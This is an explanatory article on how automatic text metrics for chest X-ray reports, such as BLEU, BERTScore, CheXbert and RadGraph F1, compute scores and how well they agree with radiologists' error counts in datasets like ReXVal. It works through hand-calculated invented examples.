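# How well automatic text metrics for radiology reports agree with radiologists' error judgments

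## What does it mean for a metric to agree with a radiologist?

A radiology report metric is a program that scores how closely a candidate report, usually written by software, matches a radiologist's reference report on the same medical image. Researchers use these metrics mostly to grade software that writes chest X-ray reports. Older metrics count shared words, and newer ones look for shared medical content. Developers read a good score as a sign that the candidate contains few mistakes. To test this, researchers have radiologists count the mistakes in a set of candidates and then check whether scores fall as the counts rise.

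### What the report contains

Much of the research on metrics uses reports from MIMIC-CXR, an archive of 227,835 chest X-ray studies of 65,379 patients at one Boston hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR*). A study is one or more images with a single report. Radiologists wrote these reports during routine care. They had a short note on the patient's condition and the reason for the examination, could compare the new image with earlier ones, and dictated to speech recognition software. In a sample of 2,238 reports, the average length was 145 words.

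A typical report has a fixed structure, though not every report has every part. *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* (Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the archive. The history lists breathlessness and lung cancer, the technique line gives the patient's position, and the comparison line names the earlier scans. The findings describe what is visible in nine sentences: low lung volumes, a heart of borderline size, nodules throughout both lungs, no new pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or pneumothorax (air around it), and signs of an old operation. The impression, a short conclusion at the end, summarizes the findings as "Innumerable pulmonary metastases. Possible mild pulmonary vascular congestion. Low lung volumes."

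Much of a radiology report describes what is absent, and radiologists differ in how many absent findings they mention. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* reviewed six sets of professional guidelines and found that only three recommend reporting normal findings. Two radiologists can therefore see the same image and agree about the patient but write reports with quite different words and lengths, and any program that compares the texts has to allow for those differences.

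### Why developers score text against text

Radiologists are the obvious people to grade generated reports, but they are scarce, which is also one reason for building the software. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2015 count of 11 radiologists for the 12 million people of Rwanda. Human evaluations are therefore small, usually covering 100 to 300 sampled cases according to *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (2024). By contrast, the public leaderboard *ReXrank* (2024) lists 16 models and has a test set of 10,000 studies. Grading every model on every study would mean reading 160,000 reports, and doing so again for each new version. A metric can score them all at almost no cost and gives the same score each time.

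The first metrics used to score generated radiology reports came from general language research. *Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2020) notes that researchers typically used BLEU and CIDEr, which measure word overlap, and that few had examined whether such metrics suit medicine.

An invented example shows why a metric might disagree with a radiologist. Suppose the reference report is "Small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." One candidate reads "No left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." Five of its six words match the reference, but it misses a condition that can need urgent treatment. Another candidate reads "There is a small pneumothorax on the left, without effusion." It is correct, but only four of its ten words match. A metric based on the share of matching words would score the wrong report much higher.

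One such case does little harm, but the harm grows when developers act on the scores. If the metric rewards phrasing, a team that trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest average score will choose the best-phrased version and leave its clinical mistakes uncorrected. The effect is stronger when teams use the metric as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model toward whatever earns a higher reward. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Quality and Diversity through Reinforcement Learning* describes a system by Delbrouck and colleagues whose reward combined RadGraph, which compares medical terms and the relations between them, with BERTScore, which compares words by meaning. Its reports scored better than those of earlier systems, but the paper also finds that reports from such systems are repetitive and lack variety. Repetition is not itself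 a medical error, but it shows that scores can rise while the reports change in ways nobody wanted.

*ReportQA* (2026) points out that clinicians make further diagnostic decisions from the report without inspecting the image themselves. If a metric misses a mistake in the report, they may have no way to catch it.

### Two kinds of number

For the ReXVal dataset (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023, *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*), six radiologists compared 200 candidate reports with their references and counted the clinically significant and insignificant errors in each. An error is clinically significant when the radiologist judges that it matters for the patient's care. A missed pneumothorax would normally count as significant, but calling a heart "mildly enlarged" where the reference has "borderline" might not, and two radiologists could reasonably disagree about it. Researchers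 usually average the counts over the radiologists, so a report can have 1.5 errors.

A metric gives each report a single score, often between 0 and 1. The score has no natural unit, so a 0.4 does not correspond to a particular number of errors, and a 0.4 on one metric is not comparable to a 0.4 on another. We therefore cannot compare the score directly with a radiologist's error count, but we can check whether the two put the reports in the same order.

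### Kendall's tau-b

The usual measure of shared order is Kendall's tau-b. Take every possible pair of reports in the set. A pair is in the right order if the report with the better score also has fewer errors, and in the wrong order if it has more. With C pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order,

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_s) × (C + D + T_e)]

where T_s is the number of pairs with equal scores but different error counts, and T_e the number with equal error counts but different scores. Pairs that tie on both drop out. The result runs from −1, a perfectly reversed order, through 0 to 1, a perfect match. (Fed directly with scores and error counts, statistical software gives a good metric a negative tau, because errors go down as scores go up. Defining "right order" as above turns the sign round, so that higher always means better agreement.)

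Four reports are enough to see it work:

| Report | Metric score | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 0.3 | 3 |

Four reports make six pairs. A has the best score and the fewest errors, so all three pairs with A are in the right order. D has the worst score and the most errors, so B–D and C–D are also in the right order. Only B–C is in the wrong order, because B scores higher but contains more errors. With five pairs right, one wrong and no ties, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

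If there are no ties, tau can be converted into the percentage of pairs that the metric orders correctly. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order, p, minus the share in the wrong order, 1 − p. This gives τ = 2p − 1, or p = (1 + τ) / 2. A tau of 0.5 therefore means that the metric orders 75% of pairs correctly and scores the worse report higher in the other 25%. Random guessing would order 50% correctly.

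Ties are common because error counts are small whole numbers before averaging. Suppose B had only 1 error, like C. Five pairs would be in the right order, none would be in the wrong order, and one would tie on errors. Tau-b would be 5 / √(5 × 6), or 0.91. It is below 1 because the metric gave different scores to two reports that the radiologists considered equally bad.

Tau doesn't depend on how far apart two reports' error counts are, so ranking a report with six errors above one with none lowers tau as much as ranking a report with two errors above one with one. Some studies instead use Pearson's r, which does depend on these distances. It measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, also on a scale from −1 to 1. For the four reports in the table, r is 0.80 with its sign reversed, while tau is 0.67. Because the same data can give different values of r and tau, a higher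 r in one study than tau in another doesn't show that the first study's metric did better.

The result also depends on which pairs are counted. ReXVal has four candidate reports for each of 50 X-ray studies, and these 200 candidates form 19,900 pairs. Only 300 of those pairs compare two reports on the same study. The rest compare reports on different studies, and a metric could do well on them partly by telling easy studies from hard ones, since a report on a normal chest has fewer opportunities for error.

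### Single reports and whole models

Everything so far concerns report-level agreement, which is whether the metric ranks individual reports in the same order as radiologists do. A leaderboard needs system-level agreement, which is whether the metric's average scores rank whole models in the order radiologists would. *ReXrank*, for example, ranks models by their average score, by default on RadCliQ, a composite metric fitted to radiologists' error counts.

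Agreeing with radiologists about single reports doesn't guarantee agreeing with them about which model is better, or vice versa. A metric that is right about single reports only slightly more often than it is wrong can still rank two models correctly, because averaging over thousands of reports reduces the random error enough to show a small real difference. A metric that gives short sentences higher scores may order each model's reports sensibly but still rank a terse model above a more accurate, wordier one.

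*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation Metrics for Chest X-Ray Reports* (Rawat, 2022), a master's thesis at MIT, gives results for both single reports and whole systems. Three radiologists rated 501 candidate reports for 167 X-rays on a scale from 1 to 7. On single reports, the best metric was BLEURT, a language model trained to score text, but its correlation with the radiologists' average was only 0.55. The weakest metric's correlation was around 0.3. Pairs of radiologists correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.72. On whole systems, the general text metrics and the radiologists' overall ratings ranked the same method first out of five, and all ranked randomly drawn reports last. This is limited evidence of agreement, because five methods allow only ten comparisons and the random reports are the easiest to spot. Higher in the ranking, the metrics disagreed about whether one of the neural models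 was better than copying the report of the most similar X-ray.

### Against the reference or against the image

Agreement also depends on what counts as an error. The ReXVal radiologists counted errors against the reference report, without judging the image. This is a fair test of a text metric because the radiologists and the metric compare the same two reports. But the reference is one radiologist's account and can omit findings. If a model correctly mentions an old rib fracture that the reference omits, the comparison counts it as a false finding. If the reference calls a shadow unchanged since last year, a model that never received last year's image is unlikely to match that statement. A metric can therefore agree closely with the radiologists' error counts and still give a misleading measure of how accurately a report describes the patient.

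Radiologists who judge against the image avoid this problem, but they also use information that the metric lacks. Agreement may therefore be lower for reasons that have little to do with how well the metric compares texts.

### The pilot study of 2021

Boag, Kané and colleagues (2021) took the second route in an early test of metrics against clinical judgment, *A Pilot Study in Surveying Clinical Judgments to Evaluate Radiology Report Generation*. They asked radiologists to rank reports and compared the results with existing metrics. Co-author Rawat's thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment. Two radiologists each saw 100 chest X-rays and ranked four reports for each one by how well they described the image. The four were the reference report, the report of the most similar X-ray in the archive, a report drawn at random, and a text from a simple model that strings words together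 three at a time.

The four reports for each image form six pairs, or 600 in all. The radiologists ordered 459 of these pairs the same way. Among the 300 pairs that don't include the reference report, they agreed on 199, or 66%. Rawat then tested the metrics on those 199 pairs.

| Method of choosing the better report | Same choice as both radiologists | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (smoothed variant) | 61.3% | 0% |
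| BERTScore | 61.3% | 0% |
| CIDEr | 58.8% | 0% |
| Dale-Chall readability formula | 58.3% | 0% |
| ROUGE-1 | 56.3% | 1% |
| Take the shorter report | 54.3% | 0.5% |
| BLEU-4 | 50.8% | 0% |
| Random score | 50.0% | 0% |
| CheXpert labels, accuracy | 43.7% | 24.6% |
| CheXpert labels, recall | 29.6% | 41.7% |

By the conversion above, 61.3% corresponds to a tau of about 0.23. The Dale-Chall formula estimates how hard a text is to read and does not use the reference, yet it trails the best metrics by only six pairs out of 199. With so few pairs, chance alone can move a percentage by about seven points in either direction, so the table does not show whether BERTScore performs better or worse than the Dale-Chall formula.

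The low figures for CheXpert, a program that labels a report for 14 common observations, are partly due to ties. Two reports often had the same CheXpert accuracy, and a tie could not count as agreement. When the accuracies differed, the metric agreed with the radiologists about 58% of the time, much like the other metrics.

The pilot's candidate reports were poor even by the standards of the time. The radiologists ranked the report of the most similar X-ray barely above the random one (average ranks of 2.66 and 2.72), so in many pairs they must have been choosing the less wrong of two wrong reports. One radiologist explained that factual correctness came first, and that good writing could not make up for wrong facts. A ranking records only the outcome of that reasoning, not how many mistakes the radiologist found in each report or which of them would have mattered for the patient.

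## How does each metric turn two reports into a score?

BLEU and ROUGE compare the words of two reports directly. BERTScore compares vectors that a language model computes for those words. The CheXbert and RadGraph metrics first extract medical content from each report and then compare what they have extracted. Take a short invented reference report and two candidates:

- Reference: "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."
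- Candidate A: "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."
- Candidate B: "Tiny effusion at the right base. No pneumothorax."

Candidate A puts the fluid on the wrong side of the chest, which matters if someone is about to drain it. Candidate B says much the same as the reference in other words. The base is the lowest part of the lung, where fluid collects when a patient sits up, and "tiny" is at most one step down from "small". A radiologist would normally count a location error in A and at most a trivial error in B, so a metric that agreed with radiologists would score B higher.

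Most metrics use precision, recall or both. Precision (P) is the share of the candidate's content that also occurs in the reference, so false statements lower it. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's content that also occurs in the candidate, so omissions lower it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), and is low if either is low.

### BLEU-2

BLEU comes from machine translation and uses only precision. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words, and BLEU-2 counts runs of one and two. If p₁ is the share of the candidate's single words that occur in the reference, and p₂ the share of its word pairs, then

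BLEU-2 = BP × √(p₁ × p₂)

BP is the brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference. If the candidate has only c words and the reference has r, it equals e^(1 − r/c). Both candidates here are long enough to escape it. Ignoring punctuation and capital letters, the scores are:

| Candidate | Words matched | Pairs matched | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | √(5/6 × 3/5) = 0.71 |
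| B | 4 of 8 | 1 of 7 | √(4/8 × 1/7) = 0.27 |

A has one wrong word, "left", which costs it one word match and two pair matches ("small left" and "left pleural"). Half of B's words do not appear in the reference, and the only pair they share is "no pneumothorax". A therefore scores more than twice as high as B, even though A names the wrong side and B is correct.

The brevity penalty lowers the scores of very short candidates, which can easily have perfect precision. "No pneumothorax." matches on both its words and on its only pair, but it has two words and the reference has six, so the penalty cuts its score from 1 to e^(−2), or 0.14. Repeating a phrase that is sure to match could also inflate precision. BLEU prevents this by clipping, which means that each word or pair in the reference can match only once, so "No pneumothorax. No pneumothorax." has two matching words out of four.

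BLEU gives every word the same weight, whatever it means. If only the reference's "small" changes to "tiny", BLEU-2 is 0.82, compared with 0.71 if only "right" changes to "left". The harmless change scores higher only because of word position. "Small" opens the report and belongs to one pair of adjacent words, while "right" belongs to two. BLEU also doesn't measure omissions directly. Its brevity penalty depends on length alone, so a candidate that leaves out the effusion but adds a sentence about the bones gets no penalty.

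*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) explains that standard BLEU scores a whole model by adding up the matches over all its reports and dividing by the total number of n-grams. For A and B together, this gives 9 of 14 words and 4 of 12 pairs, for a score of 0.46, while the average of the two separate scores is 0.49. When reports are scored separately, a candidate with no matching pair scores zero, however many single words match, because the formula multiplies the two shares. For example, "Right effusion, small." would score zero against the reference. Pooling mostly avoids this problem, and smoothed variants, like the one in the 2021 pilot study, adjust the counts to avoid it.

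### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that both reports contain in the same order. Other words may stand in between. If this list has L words, precision is L/c, recall is L/r, and

ROUGE-L F1 = 2L / (c + r)

A and the reference have five words in common in the same order: "small", "pleural", "effusion", "no", "pneumothorax". This gives 10/12, or 0.83. B also contains both "effusion" and "right", but in the opposite order from the reference, so only one of them can count. Its longest common subsequence is "effusion", "no", "pneumothorax", and its score is 6/14, or 0.43. (Some programs report only the recall, which would be 0.83 for A and 0.50 for B.)

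ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so it doesn't depend on neighbouring words as BLEU does. It gives the same score, 0.83, whether "right" is changed to "left" or "small" to "tiny". But it depends more than BLEU on the order of the whole report. For example, a candidate could contain the reference's two sentences in reverse order: "No pneumothorax. Small right pleural effusion." The longest common subsequence is the four words about the effusion, which gives a score of 0.67, so this error-free report scores lower than A. BLEU-2 gives it 0.89 because only one word pair is lost. ROUGE-L's larger penalty doesn't reflect an error, since radiologists may describe the heart before or after the lungs.

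### BERTScore

Exact matching fails on paraphrases in any subject. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second sentence means the same as the reference. They developed BERTScore to solve this problem and tested it on the output of 363 machine translation and image captioning systems, not on medical reports.

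A language model such as BERT first splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so "effusion" gets a somewhat different vector after "small" than after "no". BERTScore then measures how similar two tokens are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

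The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. For every token in the reference, the program finds the candidate token with the highest cosine, and the average of these highest values is the recall. It does the same from the candidate's side to get the precision. With m tokens xᵢ in the reference and n tokens yⱼ in the candidate,

R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

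and BERTScore is usually the F1 of the two. The matching is "greedy", which means that each token takes its best partner regardless of what the other tokens have taken. Several tokens can share a partner, so nothing here corresponds to BLEU's clipping.

The model computes the actual cosines, but invented values can show the arithmetic. Suppose each of the five words that A shares with the reference has a cosine of 0.98 with its counterpart, slightly below 1 because the context has changed, and "left" has a cosine of 0.90 with "right". That high value is plausible because the two words appear in nearly the same sentences. Precision and recall are then both (5 × 0.98 + 0.90) / 6, or 0.967. For B, "tiny" can now match "small", the improvement Zhang and colleagues wanted, but "at", "the" and "base" have no good counterparts and lower the precision.

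In the calculation for A, the low cosine between "left" and "right" lowers the average by only 0.013. In a report of 145 words, the average length in the MIMIC-CXR sample, the same difference of 0.08 on one word would lower it by less than 0.001. BERTScore keeps some information about meaning but averages it over all tokens, and the average doesn't show which token was wrong or whether the error mattered.

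Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare tokens more influence. A token's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it. If 800 of 1,000 references mention "pneumothorax", its weight is 0.22, while a token found in only one reference has a weight of 6.9. This may not help much in chest X-ray reports, since radiologists routinely mention the most urgent conditions to rule them out.

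Raw BERTScores tend to lie in a narrow range near the top of the scale. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues rescale them:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

The baseline b is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences from the web. With an invented baseline of 0.80, A's 0.967 becomes 0.83. Rescaling stretches all scores equally and doesn't change their order, so Kendall's tau stays the same. A rescaled score of 0 is the average for two random web sentences. Two random chest X-ray reports have much more in common, so even a report on the wrong patient can score well above 0.

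### The CheXbert labeller

CheXbert (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) is a program that reduces a report to 14 labels. Twelve are for abnormalities: enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central chest), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), lung lesion, lung opacity, edema, consolidation, pneumonia, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), pneumothorax, pleural effusion, other pleural abnormalities and fracture. Another covers support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and the last is "No Finding". Each of the first 13 can be positive, negative, uncertain or blank, where blank means the report doesn't mention it. "No Finding" can only be positive or blank.

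The program passes the report through a version of BERT, which produces one vector for the whole text. Fourteen small classifiers each use this vector to choose the state of one label. Smit and colleagues first trained the model on labels that CheXpert, an older rule-based program, had assigned to about 190,000 reports. They then trained it further on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists and on copies of those reports that were machine-translated into German and back to vary the wording.

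The two rounds of training make the labels less dependent on fixed phrases. One test report contained "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", and the rule-based program labelled the fracture as positive because none of its negation rules matched the phrase. Even a model trained only on the rule-based labels got this right and recognized misspellings such as "cariomegaly".

On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXbert's average F1 against a radiologist's labels was 0.798, compared with 0.805 for a second radiologist and 0.743 for the rule-based program. CheXbert's F1 varied widely by label, from 0.93 for pneumothorax and 0.92 for pleural effusion down to 0.66 for lung lesions and 0.53 for other pleural abnormalities. When a candidate and a reference report differ on a label with low F1, the difference may well be a labelling error.

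### CheXbert F1

To compute CheXbert F1, a program labels both reports and compares the conditions marked as present. With TP for conditions present in both, FP for those only in the candidate and FN for those only in the reference,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If CheXbert works correctly, the reference, A and B all receive the same labels. Pleural effusion is positive, pneumothorax is negative, and the other 12 labels are blank. So TP is 1, FP and FN are 0, and both candidates get a perfect score. B deserves this score because it only rewords the reference. But the labels don't record side, size or position, so CheXbert F1 doesn't reflect how A differs from the reference.

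Most reports have only a few positive labels, so a single report's F1 score can take only a few values, and ties are common. The CheXpert labels in the pilot study had the same problem. If neither text has a positive label among those in use, as can happen with a normal report, F1 is 0/0 and the researcher has to choose a value. The researcher also has to decide whether "uncertain" counts as present or absent, because F1 allows only two states.

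Many researchers use only five labels. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) follows earlier work in using atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. Pneumothorax is not among the five, so missing one does not lower a candidate's score on this version of the metric.

For a set of reports, there are two ways to average. Micro-averaging adds up TP, FP and FN over all labels and computes one F1, so common conditions dominate. Macro-averaging computes an F1 for each label and takes the mean, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one. Suppose a model gets 40 effusions right, with 10 false ones and 10 missed, but finds only 1 pneumothorax out of 4 and adds 1 false one:

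| Label | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Micro-average | 41 | 11 | 13 | 0.77 |
| Macro-average | | | | 0.57 |

The micro-average is nearly as high as the F1 for effusion alone, although the model missed three quarters of the pneumothoraces.

### CheXbert similarity

CheXbert similarity uses the same labeller but compares two vectors by their cosine. Published descriptions disagree about which vectors these are. Some describe them as lists of numbers that encode each report's 14 labels. The ReXVal documentation by Yu and colleagues and *RadEval* by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe them as CheXbert's embeddings, the vectors that the model computes before it assigns any labels. The ReXVal files abbreviate the metric to "s_emb", which also suggests embeddings but doesn't settle the question.

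If the metric compares labels, A and B both have a similarity of exactly 1 with the reference. For other candidates, the similarity depends on how the program turns labels into numbers. If it uses 1 for positive and 0 for everything else, a candidate that correctly reports the effusion but adds a false edema has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71. As with CheXbert F1, the similarity can take only a limited number of values.

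If the metric compares embeddings, almost any change of wording changes the score a little, so A would probably score slightly below 1 and exact ties would be rare. But the score wouldn't necessarily reflect how serious the mistake is. Training only required the embedding to carry the information the 14 classifiers needed, and none of them had to distinguish left from right. There is therefore little reason to expect a wrong side to lower the similarity more than harmless rewording does.

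### RadGraph F1

RadGraph keeps much more of the report. It represents the report as a graph of words or short phrases, called entities, connected by labelled arrows, called relations (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021, *RadGraph*).

An entity has one of four types. It can be anatomy, such as "lung", or an observation that is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Observations include diseases and visible features but also descriptive words such as "increased". There are three kinds of relation:

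- *Modify* connects a describing word to what it describes, either between two observations or between two anatomy entities.
- *Located at* connects an observation to a part of the body.
- *Suggestive of* connects one observation to another that the radiologist infers from it.

Applied by hand, these rules give the following graphs for the example. They are illustrative, and the trained program might divide the sentences differently.

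| | Reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present observations | small, effusion | small, effusion | tiny, effusion |
| Absent observations | pneumothorax | pneumothorax | pneumothorax |
| Anatomy | right, pleural | left, pleural | right, base |
| Modify | small → effusion; right → pleural | small → effusion; left → pleural | tiny → effusion; right → base |
| Located at | effusion → pleural | effusion → pleural | effusion → base |

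The word "no" is not an entity, because the type of "pneumothorax" already marks it as absent. If A contained "No pneumothorax" and the reference described one as present, the word would match but its type would not, so the entity would count as wrong.

In the version used with ReXVal, two entities match if they have the same words and the same type. Two relations match if they are of the same kind and both of their entities match. The program computes one F1 for entities and another for relations and takes the mean:

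RadGraph F1 = (F1 of entities + F1 of relations) / 2

Each graph in the example has five entities and three relations, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. A matches 4 of 5 entities and 2 of 3 relations, so its score is (0.80 + 0.67) / 2, or 0.73. B matches 3 of 5 entities ("effusion", "right" and "pneumothorax") and no relations, so its score is (0.60 + 0) / 2, or 0.30.

Unlike CheXbert F1, RadGraph F1 penalizes A for having the wrong side. But it counts "tiny" and "small" as different entities, just as BLEU counts them as different words. A single change can also affect several items, as in B, where replacing "pleural" with "base" breaks both the *located at* relation and one of the *modify* relations. The score isn't weighted by clinical importance, so getting "small" wrong loses A one entity and one relation, the same as getting "right" wrong.

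The graphs come from a trained program, which makes mistakes. To train it, radiologists labeled 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations in 500 MIMIC-CXR reports. Jain and colleagues measured its F1 at 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for relations on new MIMIC-CXR reports, and at 0.91 and 0.73 on reports from Stanford. The score for relations was lower on the Stanford reports partly because the correct graphs for those reports are less certain. The radiologists' own benchmark for relations was 0.745 on them, compared with 0.947 on MIMIC-CXR.

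Together, the scores that can be worked out by hand are:

| Metric | A (wrong side) | B (correct, reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| CheXbert F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

None of the four metrics scores the correct report higher, and three score the wrong one clearly higher. They can still be useful for ranking reports. A and B each differ from the reference in only a few words and in one direction, but real candidates often miss several findings or add several false ones. Such candidates usually also share fewer words, labels and entities with their references, so the scores can track error counts even though none of the metrics identifies errors directly.

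### One name, several versions

Two papers can report a metric under the same name but calculate it differently. For example, counting each full stop as a word raises A's BLEU-2 from 0.71 to 0.79 and B's from 0.27 to 0.45. Delbrouck and colleagues report BLEU-4, which also uses runs of three and four words. Without punctuation, A's BLEU-4 is 0.54 and B's is zero.

RadGraph F1 has at least four versions. Besides the mean of two F1 scores, there are three that Delbrouck and colleagues designed as rewards for training report-writing models. Each of these converts the graph into a single set of items and computes one F1. The simplest uses only entities and their types. Another adds to each entity a yes or no for whether it has any relation. The strictest uses complete relations, including the entity at the other end, plus any entities that have no relation. By hand, they give:

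| Version of RadGraph F1 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of entity F1 and relation F1 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Entities and types | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Entities, types and whether a relation exists | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Entities with complete relations | 0.75 | 0.25 |

B's score more than doubles from the strictest version to the most lenient. Even the strictest version can be implemented in more than one way. In the reference, "pleural" has relations pointing to it but none starting from it. In the last row, it counts as having a relation. If a program counts only relations that start from an entity, A gets 0.80 and B gets 0.20.

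The differences are just as large on real model output. Xu and colleagues, whose RadEval toolkit collects many metrics, scored the findings that several models wrote for MIMIC-CXR. For the model CheXagent, the three versions by Delbrouck and colleagues give scores from 17.4 to 26.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. A reader who compared the lower score in one paper with the higher score in another would see a large improvement even though the model's output was the same.

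The choice of CheXbert labels can change which model ranks first. In the same test, the larger version of a model called Libra scored 61.5 on five labels, ahead of CheXagent at 60.1, but CheXagent led 55.1 to 53.7 on all 14 labels. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* avoids some of this ambiguity by giving micro- and macro-averages for both the 14 findings and the five most common. Its researchers also found that CheXbert's performance varied on their own dataset, so they built a second labeller with a DeepSeek language model and reported scores from both. A different labeller can give the same two reports a different F1, so this adds another version of the score.

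Most of the variation in BERTScore comes from the underlying language model. Zhang and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer model, for English, while the ReXVal scores come from the smaller distilroberta-base with rescaling. Xu and colleagues note that other studies vary the number of layers or omit the rescaling. Omitting the rescaling doesn't change how reports rank, but using a different model can, because word similarities differ between models.

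Xu and colleagues also trained a model on radiology reports. To test it, they took reports with known labels and searched a collection for the five most similar to each. With their model, 60% of the retrieved reports had the same label, compared with 47% with the original BERT. The choice of model therefore affects which reports come out as similar, though the test didn't measure agreement with radiologists' error counts.

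Programs also change over time. *RadGraph-XL* describes a later set of 2,300 annotated reports, which covers CT and MRI scans as well as chest X-rays. A program trained on this set may extract different entities from the same sentence, which changes RadGraph F1 even if the formula stays the same. Composite metrics such as RadCliQ add up several of these scores, so these differences affect them too. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula, underlying model and settings.

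### LLM-based scorers

An LLM-based scorer has a large language model compare the two reports and list the errors. In GREEN (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the model lists matching findings and errors, and the score is the number of matching findings divided by the sum of matching findings and clinically significant errors. If the model lists the absent pneumothorax as A's only match and the wrong side as its only significant error, A scores 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, while B scores 1 if the model accepts both of its findings as matches.

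## How was the ReXVal dataset made?

Researchers usually test new radiology report metrics on ReXVal, a set of 200 candidate reports in which six radiologists counted the errors. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) describes correlation with such counts as the standard way to validate a metric. Yu and colleagues released ReXVal on PhysioNet, an archive for medical research data, which lists 232 publications that cite the dataset. The way Yu's team chose the candidate reports affects how we should interpret any correlation measured on them.

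### Choosing the candidates

Yu and colleagues drew 50 studies at random from the test part of MIMIC-CXR and used the radiologist's report on each as the reference. They searched 185,538 studies from the training part for candidate reports. They used only the impression from each report.

For each reference, a program computed the BLEU-2 score of every impression in the archive and kept the highest-scoring one as the metric-oracle report for BLEU. "Oracle" fits because the search uses the reference itself, which a real report-writing system doesn't have. The program then repeated the search with BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1, so each study has four candidates, one for each metric.

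One reference report rules out an acute problem in the heart or lungs, then describes low volumes in both lungs, crowded vessel and airway markings, and atelectasis at both bases. The report with the highest BERTScore also rules out an acute problem and mentions the low volumes and atelectasis, but omits the crowding. The report with the highest RadGraph F1 mentions only the low volumes in both lungs. Both are reasonable matches, and a radiologist can identify what each one is missing.

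The search could also return exact copies of the reference. The most common impression in the archive is "No acute cardiopulmonary process." If a reference consists of that sentence alone, its copies in the archive get the top score on every metric, so several of the candidates for that study can have no errors. The researchers also used this sentence as a fallback for RadGraph F1 when no report in the archive scored above zero.

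### Counting the errors

For each study, the radiologists saw a survey page with the reference at the top and the four candidates below it in random order. They did not know where the candidates came from. For each candidate, they counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately in six categories. Each radiologist gave 12 counts per candidate, and the whole dataset has 14,400 counts.

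The examples in this table are invented:

| Category | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| False prediction of a finding | "No pneumothorax." | "Small left pneumothorax." |
| Omission of a finding | "Mild edema. Rib fracture." | "Mild edema." |
| Wrong location or position | "Right lower lobe pneumonia." | "Left lower lobe pneumonia." |
| Wrong severity | "Small pleural effusion." | "Large pleural effusion." |
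| Comparison that the reference does not make | "Left pleural effusion." | "Left pleural effusion, larger than yesterday." |
| Omitted comparison that describes a change | "Edema has improved since the last study." | "Mild edema." |

An error in any category can be significant or insignificant. The distinction follows RADPEER, a program of the American College of Radiology in which radiologists review each other's work. In *ReEvalMed*'s own set of rewritten reports (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, changing a "mildly enlarged" heart to a "severely enlarged" one is a significant error of severity, while changing "severe" to "moderate-to-severe" is an insignificant one.

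The category names are ambiguous in some cases, so two radiologists who notice the same mistake could count different numbers of errors. For example, if the reference has an effusion on the right and the candidate has one on the left, one radiologist could count a single wrong location, while another could count two errors, a false finding on the left and an omission on the right.

Some mistakes have no obvious category. Li and colleagues call the six categories reasonable but coarse, and list size, distance, expressions of uncertainty and internal contradictions among the things they capture poorly. In one of their examples, a 3 cm mass becomes an 8 cm mass. In another, the reference report states that pneumonia cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the image, and the rewritten report states that it is present. A ReXVal radiologist would have had to record the first perhaps as a severity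 error and the second as a false finding. Several LLM-based scorers, including GREEN, use the same six categories, so they have the same gaps.

### Why use an archive instead of a model?

Yu and colleagues give two reasons for retrieving reports. The first is that radiologists can count individual errors only if the two reports are fairly similar. Suppose the reference describes a small effusion and the candidate describes a pacemaker, an old fracture and widespread tumours. The candidate is wrong, but the number of errors depends on how finely the radiologist divides up the text. The count is clear when the candidate differs from the reference in one or two places.

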